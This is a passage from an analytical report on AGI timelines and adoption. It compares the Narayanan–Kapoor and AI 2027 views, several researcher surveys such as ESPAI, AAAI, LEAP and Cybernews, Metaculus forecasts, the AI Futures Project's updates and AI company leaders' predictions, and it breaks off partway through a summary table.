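The main disagreement is about how anyone could build strong AGI. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI can't be developed in a laboratory alone, because it would need long experience of the real world, which would limit the pace of progress. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

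Narayanan has since given more weight to the possibility that he is wrong. In the 2025 guide, he and Kapoor presented their framework as valid even if AI learned to improve itself, though they admitted in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. Narayanan opened his July 2026 talk by saying that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by self-improvement. He still doesn't expect any laboratory milestone to suddenly put everyone out of work. In *At a glance*, an index of their essays, he and Kapoor write that two case studies they published in August provide early evidence that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

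Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, also accept that harm could come faster than benefits, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before using AI to cause damage. Their optimism about misuse depends on society's ability to strengthen its defences, not on slow adoption. Someone could reasonably accept their view of the labour market and still worry about a sudden cyberattack.

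### Ten conditions and a 0.4% chance

In an older argument for slow change, adoption is one of a long series of hurdles. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, estimates the probability that by 2043 AI will do nearly all valuable human work, at scale and for less than $25 an hour. It lists ten conditions and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have been met.

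| Condition | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies make cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
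| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

The multiplication is valid if each probability really does take the earlier conditions as given. For two conditions, the rule is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

People may judge B more or less on its own, which makes the product too low whenever the same underlying cause would make both conditions more likely. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is fairly easy to develop. If it is, each of five technical conditions has a 90% chance of being met, and otherwise each has a 10% chance. Each condition alone then has a 50% chance, and multiplying the five gives 3%. But the true chance of meeting all five is about 30%, because they are likely to be met together if AI is easy to develop.

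Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to avoid this problem. They assumed, for example, that a world close to such AI would build chip factories and power stations much faster than we do today, and would face a higher risk of war and regulation. But they were pessimistic about how much AI would speed up work on chips, and they still seem to have underestimated how closely the technical conditions are linked. An AI with the right algorithms for nearly all work could help engineers make learning faster, computing cheaper and robots better. If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had given each of the four technical conditions after the first an 80% chance, their final estimate would have been about 9%.

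Timing also links the conditions, because faster technical progress leaves less time for a war, pandemic or depression to interfere.

The lowest estimate, 16% for cost, now looks the most doubtful. It relies on a guess about how much computation the human brain performs and an expectation that hardware will improve slowly. In May 2026, Google said that its agents had built a simple operating system using 2.6 billion tokens, for $917. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues have good reasons to question how independently the agents worked, but the price is still informative. At that rate, the 500,000 tokens that Chan and colleagues allow for a researcher's daily work would cost about 18 cents, compared with $200 for eight hours at $25 an hour. AI that could do all human work might need far more computation per task, and the two token counts may not be strictly comparable, but the AI would still be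 cheaper if its true cost were several hundred times higher.

The 0.4% figure also applies to a very demanding target. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders require robots and nearly complete automation, and they say that even automating all driving jobs wouldn't count. They expected "stunning advancements" in AI by 2043, so their argument is compatible with AI transforming office work, science or war well before then.

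### What has happened so far?

By some measures, AI is spreading extremely quickly. According to Anthropic, 40% of American employees said in 2025 that they used AI at work, up from 20% in 2023, and AI took two years to reach a level of adoption that the internet took about five years to reach. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. The AI Futures Project says that spending on AI is growing unusually fast by historical standards, which is better evidence that people find it valuable than the number of free accounts.

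Narayanan and Kapoor object that people may have access to AI without using it much. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on a given day. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but workers used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If AI made those hours a quarter more productive, productivity across the whole economy would rise by between 0.1% and 0.9%.

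The figures on working hours are more than two years old, and another part of their case now looks weaker. In 2025 they pointed out that ChatGPT, after its fast start, apparently took another year to grow from 100 million users to 200 million, suggesting that most curious people had already tried it. The total has since risen sixfold. But the distinction between using AI and gaining much from it is still important.

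A study of programmers by Demirer, Musolff and Yang gives clearer evidence of that gap. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports their finding that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match.

Bottlenecks could explain this, because programmers also have to decide what to build, review the code, test it and persuade people to use it. If AI made coding 2.8 times as fast and changed nothing else, a 30% rise in releases would mean that coding had been just over a third of the work. That share is plausible, although the estimate assumes the 180% increase at the top of the range, and more coding activity doesn't always mean more useful code. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this result in the early years, but it doesn't show that the remaining work will stay slow, since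 agents are also learning to test and review code.

The effects on the whole economy are smaller still. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan cited the journalist Derek Thompson's observations that American GDP growth had been about average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI. But their original essay mentions substantial job losses among copywriters and translators.

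These figures count against predictions that AI would already have caused mass unemployment. They do little to settle the dispute with *AI 2027*, which also predicts gradual effects until AI is much more capable. Slow growth now could even come before a boom. Firms often spend time and money reorganising around a new technology before they produce more, so measured productivity can stagnate or fall at first and rise later, a pattern economists call a productivity J-curve. Average growth in 2026 fits both the early part of a J-curve and a future in which AI's benefits remain modest.

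### Is the dispute really about technology?

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disagreements over whether AGI will transform society are mostly about how technology changes history rather than about AI itself. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect profound change, and "skeptics", who doubt that AI can or will bring it about. Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, while weak ones think it is only likely. According to Fisher and Severini, the two camps differ over whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead people can sensibly predict, and the long-run path of technological progress.

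Their history of the transformationalists supports this. In the early 1900s, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1983, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge was sure that superhuman intelligence was coming, but thought nobody could yet predict how. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually stops improving, but says new ones always take over and keep overall progress exponential. All three made claims about the course of history that no test of a particular machine could confirm or refute.

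Fisher and Severini finished their paper in January 2025, three months before *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* appeared, so that exchange is a useful test of their claim. Part of the exchange fits the claim well. Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing new model nor an impressive one should change anyone's opinion of their framework, because it concerns what happens after a model exists. Sarma and colleagues also report that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and have the same data often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive.

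In the joint essay, however, both groups agree that life would not be normal if strong AGI arrived and people deployed it within a decade. Their remaining disagreement is largely about whether developers can build such a system without years of real-world feedback, which depends on how efficiently AI can learn. They hardly discuss whether non-biological intelligence is possible, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. Sarma and colleagues likewise treat the speed of diffusion as only one of three main disputes, alongside how far current methods can go and how suddenly AI's abilities will improve.

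Fisher and Severini's claim therefore describes the older debate about Vinge and Kurzweil better than the current one. Researchers could test part of the current disagreement by placing an AI agent in an unfamiliar company and measuring how long it takes to learn the company's unwritten procedures. If it needed a few weeks, as a good new employee might, the case for decades of delay would be much weaker. If, after a year, it still needed engineers to adapt it to each department, the comparison with electric factories would look much stronger.

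## When do AI researchers expect human-level AI?

In the latest large survey of AI researchers, the combined forecast gives a 50% chance by 2042 of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The researchers answered in December 2024, before almost two years of rapid progress. The first survey in the series, in 2016, put the 50% date at 2061.

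Researchers have answered versions of this question since the 1970s. The "answers" column below counts everyone in each survey, though in some surveys only some of them got the question about timing. A dash means there is no reliable response rate.

| Asked | Who answered | Answers | Response rate | What had to exist | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Computer scientists in or near AI | 67 | – | Intelligence at adult human level | 2022 (median guess) |
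| 2009 | People at an AGI conference | 21 | – | AI that passes a Turing test | 2040 |
| 2011 | People at an Oxford conference on machine intelligence | 35 | 41% | Human-level machine intelligence | 2050 |
| 2012–13 | Four groups, two of them conference audiences | 170 | 31% | AI that does most professions as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| 2016 | Authors at two machine-learning conferences | 352 | 21% | HLMI | 2061 |
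| 2017 | Experts in AI and robotics | about 300 | – | AI that does most professions as well as a typical human | about 2062 |
| 2019 | Authors at the same two conferences | 524 | 17% | Machines that do every or almost every human task | 2060 |
| 2022 | Authors at the same two conferences | 738 | 17% | HLMI | 2060 |
| 2023 | Authors at six AI venues | 2,778 | 15% | HLMI | 2047 |
| 2024 | Authors at the same six venues | 1,580 | about 10% | HLMI | 2042 |

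The dates don't form a single series because the surveys used different targets and combined answers differently. Most of the early polls reported the median of individual answers, while the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which supplied the 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 figures, averages respondents' probabilities for each year.

### Polls before 2016

In 1972 the British AI pioneer Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. He asked how long it would take to build a computer with the intelligence of an adult human, and had them choose from a few round numbers of years. The median answer was 50 years, and most of the other answers were either 20 years or more than 50.

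The next few polls were of people at conferences. In 2009, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel asked 21 people at a conference on AGI when a machine would pass a Turing test, which requires it to pass for a human in written conversation. When asked to assume an enormous increase in the field's funding, respondents changed their predictions by only a few years. In 2011, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed 35 people at a conference in Oxford. The median respondent gave human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2028, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2150. These dates span 122 years, so 2050 alone is a poor summary of the respondents' views.

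People who attend AGI conferences probably think AGI is worth working on now. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Bostrom tried to reach a wider group. They surveyed the audiences of conferences on AGI and on the philosophy of AI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in AI. The median estimate was 2040 overall and 2050 among the most cited authors.

*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, points out that the AGI audience, with 72 people, was still the largest of the four groups. Walsh suspected that they were predisposed to expect HLMI early, since most AI research at the time was about specialised tasks such as playing Go or reading mammograms. He put a similar question to about 300 experts in AI and robotics, including Geoffrey Hinton, Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig. Their 50% date was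 around 2062, about two decades later than Müller and Bostrom had found.

Deep learning made impressive progress between the two surveys, which, if anything, should have made the predicted date earlier. The later date supports Walsh's suspicion about who answered the earlier survey, so the move from 2040 to 2062 in the table isn't good evidence that researchers lost confidence in AI between the surveys.

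### How ESPAI works

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, has run all four rounds of ESPAI. She and her colleagues invite everyone who recently published at certain leading venues and whose contact details they can find, rather than choosing experts by reputation or by attendance at a particular event. In 2016 and 2022, the venues were the conferences NeurIPS (called NIPS until 2018) and ICML. In 2023, the team added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR, which brought the number of people invited to about 20,000.

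According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the invitation is deliberately vague. In 2023 it described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risks, so that people with strong opinions about them would be less likely to select themselves. The team also sent an advance notice and many reminders, and paid respondents $50 for about 15 minutes. Before the survey opened, test respondents took it while explaining aloud how they understood each question.

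At each stage, the survey randomly assigns respondents one of several questions or versions of a question, and a typical question goes to between 5% and 50% of them. One researcher might get the question about HLMI, while another gets a set of questions about occupations, ending with full automation of labor (FAOL). Each respondent sees either fixed probabilities or fixed numbers of years throughout, which reduces confusion.

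Grace and colleagues report that the 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents but only 1,714 answers on HLMI, because the software randomly assigned which questions each person saw. AI Impacts says that, on average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it, and that 95% of those who answered anything reached the final page. Because the assignment was random, the people who answered about HLMI should have much the same views as those who answered about FAOL, so the large difference between the two dates must come mostly from the questions rather than the respondents.

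The design does less to limit bias from researchers who never open the survey. In 2023, 15% of those contacted took part. AI Impacts considers this normal or high for a survey sent to so many people. It cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26% but implied a rate of only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. O'Donovan and colleagues' survey of AI researchers, published in 2025, had more respondents than ESPAI's 2023 round but a response rate of only 4%. ESPAI's response rate is therefore better than that of most surveys of its kind, but its results could still be biased.

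Surveying a good sample of researchers also doesn't make them good at predicting something unprecedented. Grace says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and recommends treating them as rough estimates. Individual answers differ so much that most must be far from correct, whatever happens. But governments and companies have to make decisions that depend on when HLMI might arrive, and she argues that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge.

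### From 2016 to 2023

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). The respondents' combined forecast was a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within nine years and a 50% chance within 45. For full automation of labor (FAOL), it was a 10% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 122.

The same researchers expected AI to match or surpass skilled people on 20 of 32 narrower tasks within ten years. They gave a late date for HLMI because they thought AI would take much longer to do *every* task than to do many impressive ones.

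In late 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues contacted authors from the same two conferences, along with some of the 2016 respondents. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that the new respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do all or almost all tasks humans can do by 2060. This target is a little easier than HLMI, but the date is almost the same as in the 2016 survey.

The returning respondents' answers show whether the same people had changed their minds. Over three years, their combined 50% date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was small and the change wasn't statistically significant. There was no sign that these researchers expected HLMI any sooner.

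ESPAI's 2022 round also found little change in the date for HLMI. Researchers surveyed that summer, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by about 2060. By October 2023, that date had moved to 2047. The table shows both of ESPAI's main targets.

| ESPAI round | HLMI, 50% date | Years away | FAOL, 50% date | Gap between the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 | 77 years |
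| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 56 years |

The survey didn't establish why researchers changed their minds, but the obvious explanation for the 13-year jump is the release of ChatGPT and then, in March 2023, the more capable GPT-4. Researchers had just seen a single system write programs, pass exams and hold a conversation, tasks that for decades had each seemed to need a separate system. The four new venues also make the comparison with 2022 less exact.

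The 2023 results for FAOL were a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. These dates are 10 and 69 years later than those for HLMI (2027 and 2047). Respondents therefore disagreed less about whether automation might come early than the two 50% dates suggest. They differed mostly in how likely they thought it was to take a very long time.

The FAOL date also changes more between survey rounds, partly because its curve rises slowly. In the 2023 survey, the combined probability of FAOL took 79 years to rise from 10% in 2037 to 50% in 2116, or about half a percentage point a year. The same rise took 20 years for HLMI, or two points a year. On a curve as flat as FAOL's, a small change in respondents' probabilities can shift the 50% date by decades.

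At those average rates, the 48-year change in the FAOL date since 2022 corresponds to about 24 percentage points, and the 13-year change for HLMI to about 26. Both estimates are too high, because the curves flatten as they rise. But they suggest that researchers hadn't changed their minds about occupations much more than about tasks, even though the FAOL date moved almost four times as far. Because the FAOL curve rises so slowly, its 26-year delay between 2016 and 2022 could also reflect quite a small change in opinion.

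### The 2024 round

The ESPAI team ran its fourth survey in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the respondents' expectations for advanced AI in its subtitle as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". It also calls the survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, which must be a mistake, since the same page lists 2,778 respondents for the 2023 round.

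The most detailed press account is *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. It reports a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042 and of FAOL by 2098. The team emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to researchers who had published at the six venues in 2023, and 2,052 people, or about 10%, responded. After the team excluded people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, from the Czech technology site SMARTmania, gives the same dates for the survey and its publication and also reports that about a tenth of those contacted replied.

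Removing 472 people, nearly a quarter of those who responded, may not have changed the response rate much. If the same share of the people invited were ineligible, about 10% of eligible people still responded. The drop in the response rate since 2023 is more concerning, because it leaves more room for respondents to differ from non-respondents.

Portfolio says that the time until HLMI has fallen from 45 years to 18 in eight years. Eight of those 27 years simply passed. The other 19 come from the change in the expected date, from 2061 to 2042, and nearly all of that happened after the summer of 2022. Between 2016 and 2022, researchers had kept roughly the same date in mind while it got closer. (Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 round, where Grace and colleagues have 2060, but a year makes no difference to the trend.)

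The five-year shift between the 2023 and 2024 rounds is smaller than the previous one but in some ways better evidence of a change in opinion, because the team used the same venues and almost the same questions both times. Nothing as startling as the release of ChatGPT happened between the two rounds, either. Researchers seem to have kept revising their expectations for both occupations and tasks as AI improved.

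Their new date for HLMI is close to the one Müller and Bostrom got more than a decade earlier, but it is for a much harder target. In 2012 and 2013, the median respondent thought there was a 50% chance by 2040 of AI that could do *most* professions about as well as a typical person. In 2024, researchers gave the same odds by 2042 for machines that could do *every* task better and more cheaply than people. The 2024 researchers would presumably expect AI to reach the easier target first, so they were more optimistic about its pace than the similar dates suggest.

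Researchers expect FAOL much later than HLMI. A person born in December 2024 would be 17 or 18 when the combined forecast for HLMI reached 50%, and 73 when the forecast for FAOL did. The survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definitions and wording probably contribute. Quoting only one of the two dates can give a misleading impression of how soon researchers expect AI to replace human labour.

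Both dates are outdated as a record of what researchers think. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now used as a baseline for measuring AI progress, came out two months after respondents answered. The survey also predates the agents that OpenAI used in October 2026, which completed nearly half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. People who publish in AI have had to rethink what these systems can do several times since the survey.

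A survey held today would probably give an earlier date for HLMI, since the date moved earlier in both of the last two rounds and AI has improved a lot since. How much earlier can't be predicted from past rounds, because the date barely moved for six years and then moved 13 years earlier in little more than one year. Researchers who expect the last few tasks to be extremely hard for AI may also change their forecasts little in response to faster progress on the rest. The staff of leading AI companies, who see new systems first, are probably underrepresented in ESPAI because those companies publish less than they used to.

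### Do current methods lead to AGI?

For a March 2025 report, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies, asked how likely it was that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, rather than when AGI would arrive. Of the 475 respondents, about two-thirds of whom worked at universities, 76% thought scaling was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

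This shows only that three-quarters of the researchers doubted one way of reaching AGI, though news reports could easily present it as evidence that they think AGI is far away. Someone might think that larger language models won't be enough and still expect researchers to discover the missing methods within ten years. It is also unclear what counts as scaling up a current approach. By 2025, developers were improving their models partly by training them to reason at length before answering, which a respondent could have seen as either scaling up a current approach or a new one.

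The AAAI result is therefore compatible with ESPAI's date of 2042, which is for the invention of HLMI by any method and leaves 18 years for further research. If most of the field thinks current methods are missing something, this could help explain why its forecasts are later than those of people who expect current methods to reach HLMI. But the two surveys questioned different people, so they can't show whether the researchers who doubt current methods are the same ones who gave late dates.

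### Do some researchers think AGI is already here?

The most recent poll, and one of the smallest, is an online survey of 103 researchers that the technology publication Cybernews ran from October 1 to 9, 2026. All had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, including preprints, which is a looser requirement than ESPAI's list of leading venues. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, reports that 22.3% of the respondents thought AGI already existed.

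A further 24.3% expected AGI within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. In total, about 47% thought AGI would exist by late 2028 and 66% by late 2031, so the median answer is three to five years from now. Only 3.9% thought AGI was impossible.

That seems much earlier than 2042, but the two surveys asked about different things. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. HLMI has to do every task, including physical work, more cheaply than a human worker. A researcher who watches an AI agent write software, check a legal argument and analyse an experiment could reasonably think AGI exists but HLMI is still decades away.

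The numbers are also imprecise. If the 103 respondents were a random sample, a count of 23 would be consistent with about 15% to 31% of all researchers. This range accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that people with strong opinions about AGI were more willing to answer. A publication's online poll is less protected against this than ESPAI, which invited researchers individually and described the topic vaguely. The poll also has no earlier round for comparison, so it can't show that the belief that AGI exists has become more common.

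Several people who have written AI papers hold this belief, and quite a few more think they will hold it soon, so the poll shows that it isn't confined to company executives or excitable commentators. A sample of 103 people is enough to show that, but it is too small to establish that "one in five AI researchers" believes it, or to compare groups such as academics and people in industry.

Some of the other answers suggest that respondents understood the terms loosely. Slightly more of them, 26.2%, thought AI could already improve itself recursively, which the poll described as a system helping to create a more capable version of itself, which can then repeat the process with little human involvement. Existing AI helps to build its successors, but people still do much of the work. In addition, 5.9% thought superintelligence already existed, although the poll defined it as a system considerably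 better than the best human experts across a wide range of fields. Some respondents may have been thinking of what the best systems can do in a few subjects, such as mathematics, rather than applying the poll's definitions.

The poll also included a question similar to the AAAI panel's. Of the respondents, 52.4% thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were sufficient, and 26.2% thought they might be. If all 103 people answered both questions, at least 19 must have said both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it already exists or will within five years. A few of them may have contradicted themselves, but the rest presumably expect the breakthrough soon or think it has already happened.

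## What dates do forecasters, expert panels and AI companies give?

ESPAI surveys only people who publish AI research. Economists, skilled forecasters, independent research groups and the heads of AI companies also give dates, and their dates vary even more. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually everything before 2028. In spring 2026, the experts on another panel in effect gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039.

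### The LEAP panel

That panel is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which surveys the panel's members every month over three years. FRI says LEAP has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that FRI set it up because there had been little systematic work on what these groups believe about AI and why.

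Not every LEAP panelist answers every survey. The 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. Fewer than a quarter were computer scientists, so LEAP's experts are a very different group from ESPAI's. FRI reports the superforecasters and the public separately, so readers can compare people who know about AI with people who have a good record of forecasting other things.

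Wave 8, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, included questions about AGI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it as a commercially available AI system that meets both of these conditions:

- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
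- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labor.

The panel's experts and superforecasters both gave a median probability of 80% that more than half of LEAP's members will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median date for this was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

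It is easy to read 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. But that date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree this century. To include it, multiply each conditional probability by 80%:

| Year | Chance, if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% around 2057, if it rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. This is approximate, because the medians may come from different people, but it compares better with forecasts that have no such condition.

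The bar is high in some ways, since AI that beat the best accountants, programmers and lawyers would still fail if it were poor at diplomacy. The date is also for *agreement* that AGI exists, which could come some time after AGI itself. The answers are true probabilities, unlike those to the scenario question that FRI misreported in *Introducing LEAP* and later corrected. A footnote to the results instead sets the bar at beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is stricter than the 90th percentile. The difference probably matters little, because the experts' middle 50% of probability covers 26 years.

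Even so, LEAP's experts are more cautious than ESPAI's researchers, who gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2042 even though HLMI includes physical work. The requirement for agreement may explain some of the difference, as may the presence of economists and policy researchers on LEAP's panel.

The experts also gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The superforecasters gave the same chance for 2028. Both groups therefore put this milestone about two decades before general agreement that AGI exists.

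Wave 8 is still LEAP's most recent forecast for AGI, because the next two waves covered major risks from AI and then benefits such as longer lives and greater wealth. The panelists answered Wave 8's questions before that autumn's mathematical breakthroughs and before any outsider had published a detailed study of how much AI was speeding up research inside a leading company.

### Metaculus and a blogger's estimate

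Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter forecasts, which the site then combines. Its main AGI question requires a single system that can do four things:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with expert judges trying to catch it out
- control a robot that assembles a complicated model car from instructions
- average 90% on a broad test of knowledge, with at least 75% in every subject
- solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt

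A separate question covers "weakly general" AI, which must pass a simpler Turing test and a test of common-sense language, get good marks in school mathematics and learn to play the old video game Montezuma's Revenge.

According to JLW Newsletter's *AGI Timelines* (2026), the combined forecast for the main question had a median of 2031 in February 2026, compared with 2060 in 2020. The 2026 forecast gave a 25% chance that the date would be 2027 or earlier, and the median for the weaker question was also about 2027. These forecasts are ten months old and may well have changed since.

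Metaculus's date for AGI is two decades earlier than LEAP's, but the two define AGI differently, so the gap doesn't show how much their forecasters disagree. Current models already do very well on written tests of knowledge and programming, so the Metaculus date may depend mostly on assembling the model car and on whether anyone runs the Turing test. A system could pass all four parts of the Metaculus test and still be unable to do most office jobs.

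The blogger Scott Alexander uses a definition of AGI closer to LEAP's. In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026), Alexander defines it as AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Alexander also gives even odds that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs less than ten years after that. Taken at face value, the two medians put this at around 2044, so the 2034 date could mislead a reader who wants to know when offices will change.

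### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's forecasters, in a review published in February 2026, judged that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as *AI 2027* predicted and moved their forecast for AGI to between 2029 and 2032. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reports that their forecast in early 2026 put superintelligence in 2034.

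The dates then moved earlier again. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had become only slightly earlier.

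On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, made a much larger change. They use two milestones:

- A *Superhuman AI Researcher* (SAR) exists roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.
- *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

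All of them now think SAR will likely arrive in 2027, and they give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. Eli Lifland's earlier median for SAR was about 2030.

Their main reason was a report that METR published on November 5. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. The scores of Anthropic's models, including three unreleased ones that were better than any public model, began to rise about twice as fast around October 2025. METR thought the new pace could be 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one, and guessed that AI's contribution to research explained about 80% of the speed-up. If the pace is 1.9 times what it was, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the most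 aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model had given less than a 4% chance of reaching that figure by November.

Lifland and colleagues then estimated a date for SAR in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in AI's "research taste" (its judgement about which experiments are worth running) in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated point to late 2027, and reports from staff on how much AI raises their productivity point to mid-2028. Using only the runs of the August model that match METR's estimate gives February 2027.

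That last date deserves the least weight because it comes from the extreme tail of a model that had just failed badly, and the forecasters haven't worked out why. The other methods are more informative, but they aren't independent confirmation, since several rely on events at one company over about a year.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that dates should move earlier, but he puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel has also moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

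### What people at AI companies say

Company leaders often predict when AI will automate a particular kind of work, rather than when AGI will arrive. At Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI was six to 12 months from handling most software engineering from start to finish. In October 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI set an internal goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but said the company might completely fail to meet it. In September 2026, OpenAI was still aiming for that date.

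One recent exception is Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in October that AGI was two to three years away, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). That would mean 2028 or 2029.

Other statements from the autumn describe acceleration but not where it will lead. The Random Archivist's *2027*, a post on a personal blog, quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying on October 14 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". RSI stands for recursive self-improvement. Two weeks later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, expected it to speed up the company's work further over the next 12 months. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November that "superintelligence is arriving", but he didn't say when.

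Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking personally, sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development continues at its current pace, according to HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言* (2026). Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, told an Indian conference that superintelligence could be 12 to 18 months away, according to NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*. Turner didn't give a probability, so this is a claim about what is possible rather than a best guess.

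The table groups these forecasts by what has to exist.

| Milestone | Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Automated AI research** | | | |
| Automated AI researcher | OpenAI (a goal) | September 2026 | March 2028 |
| SAR | Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Likely in 2027 |
| SAR | Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| **AGI** | | | |
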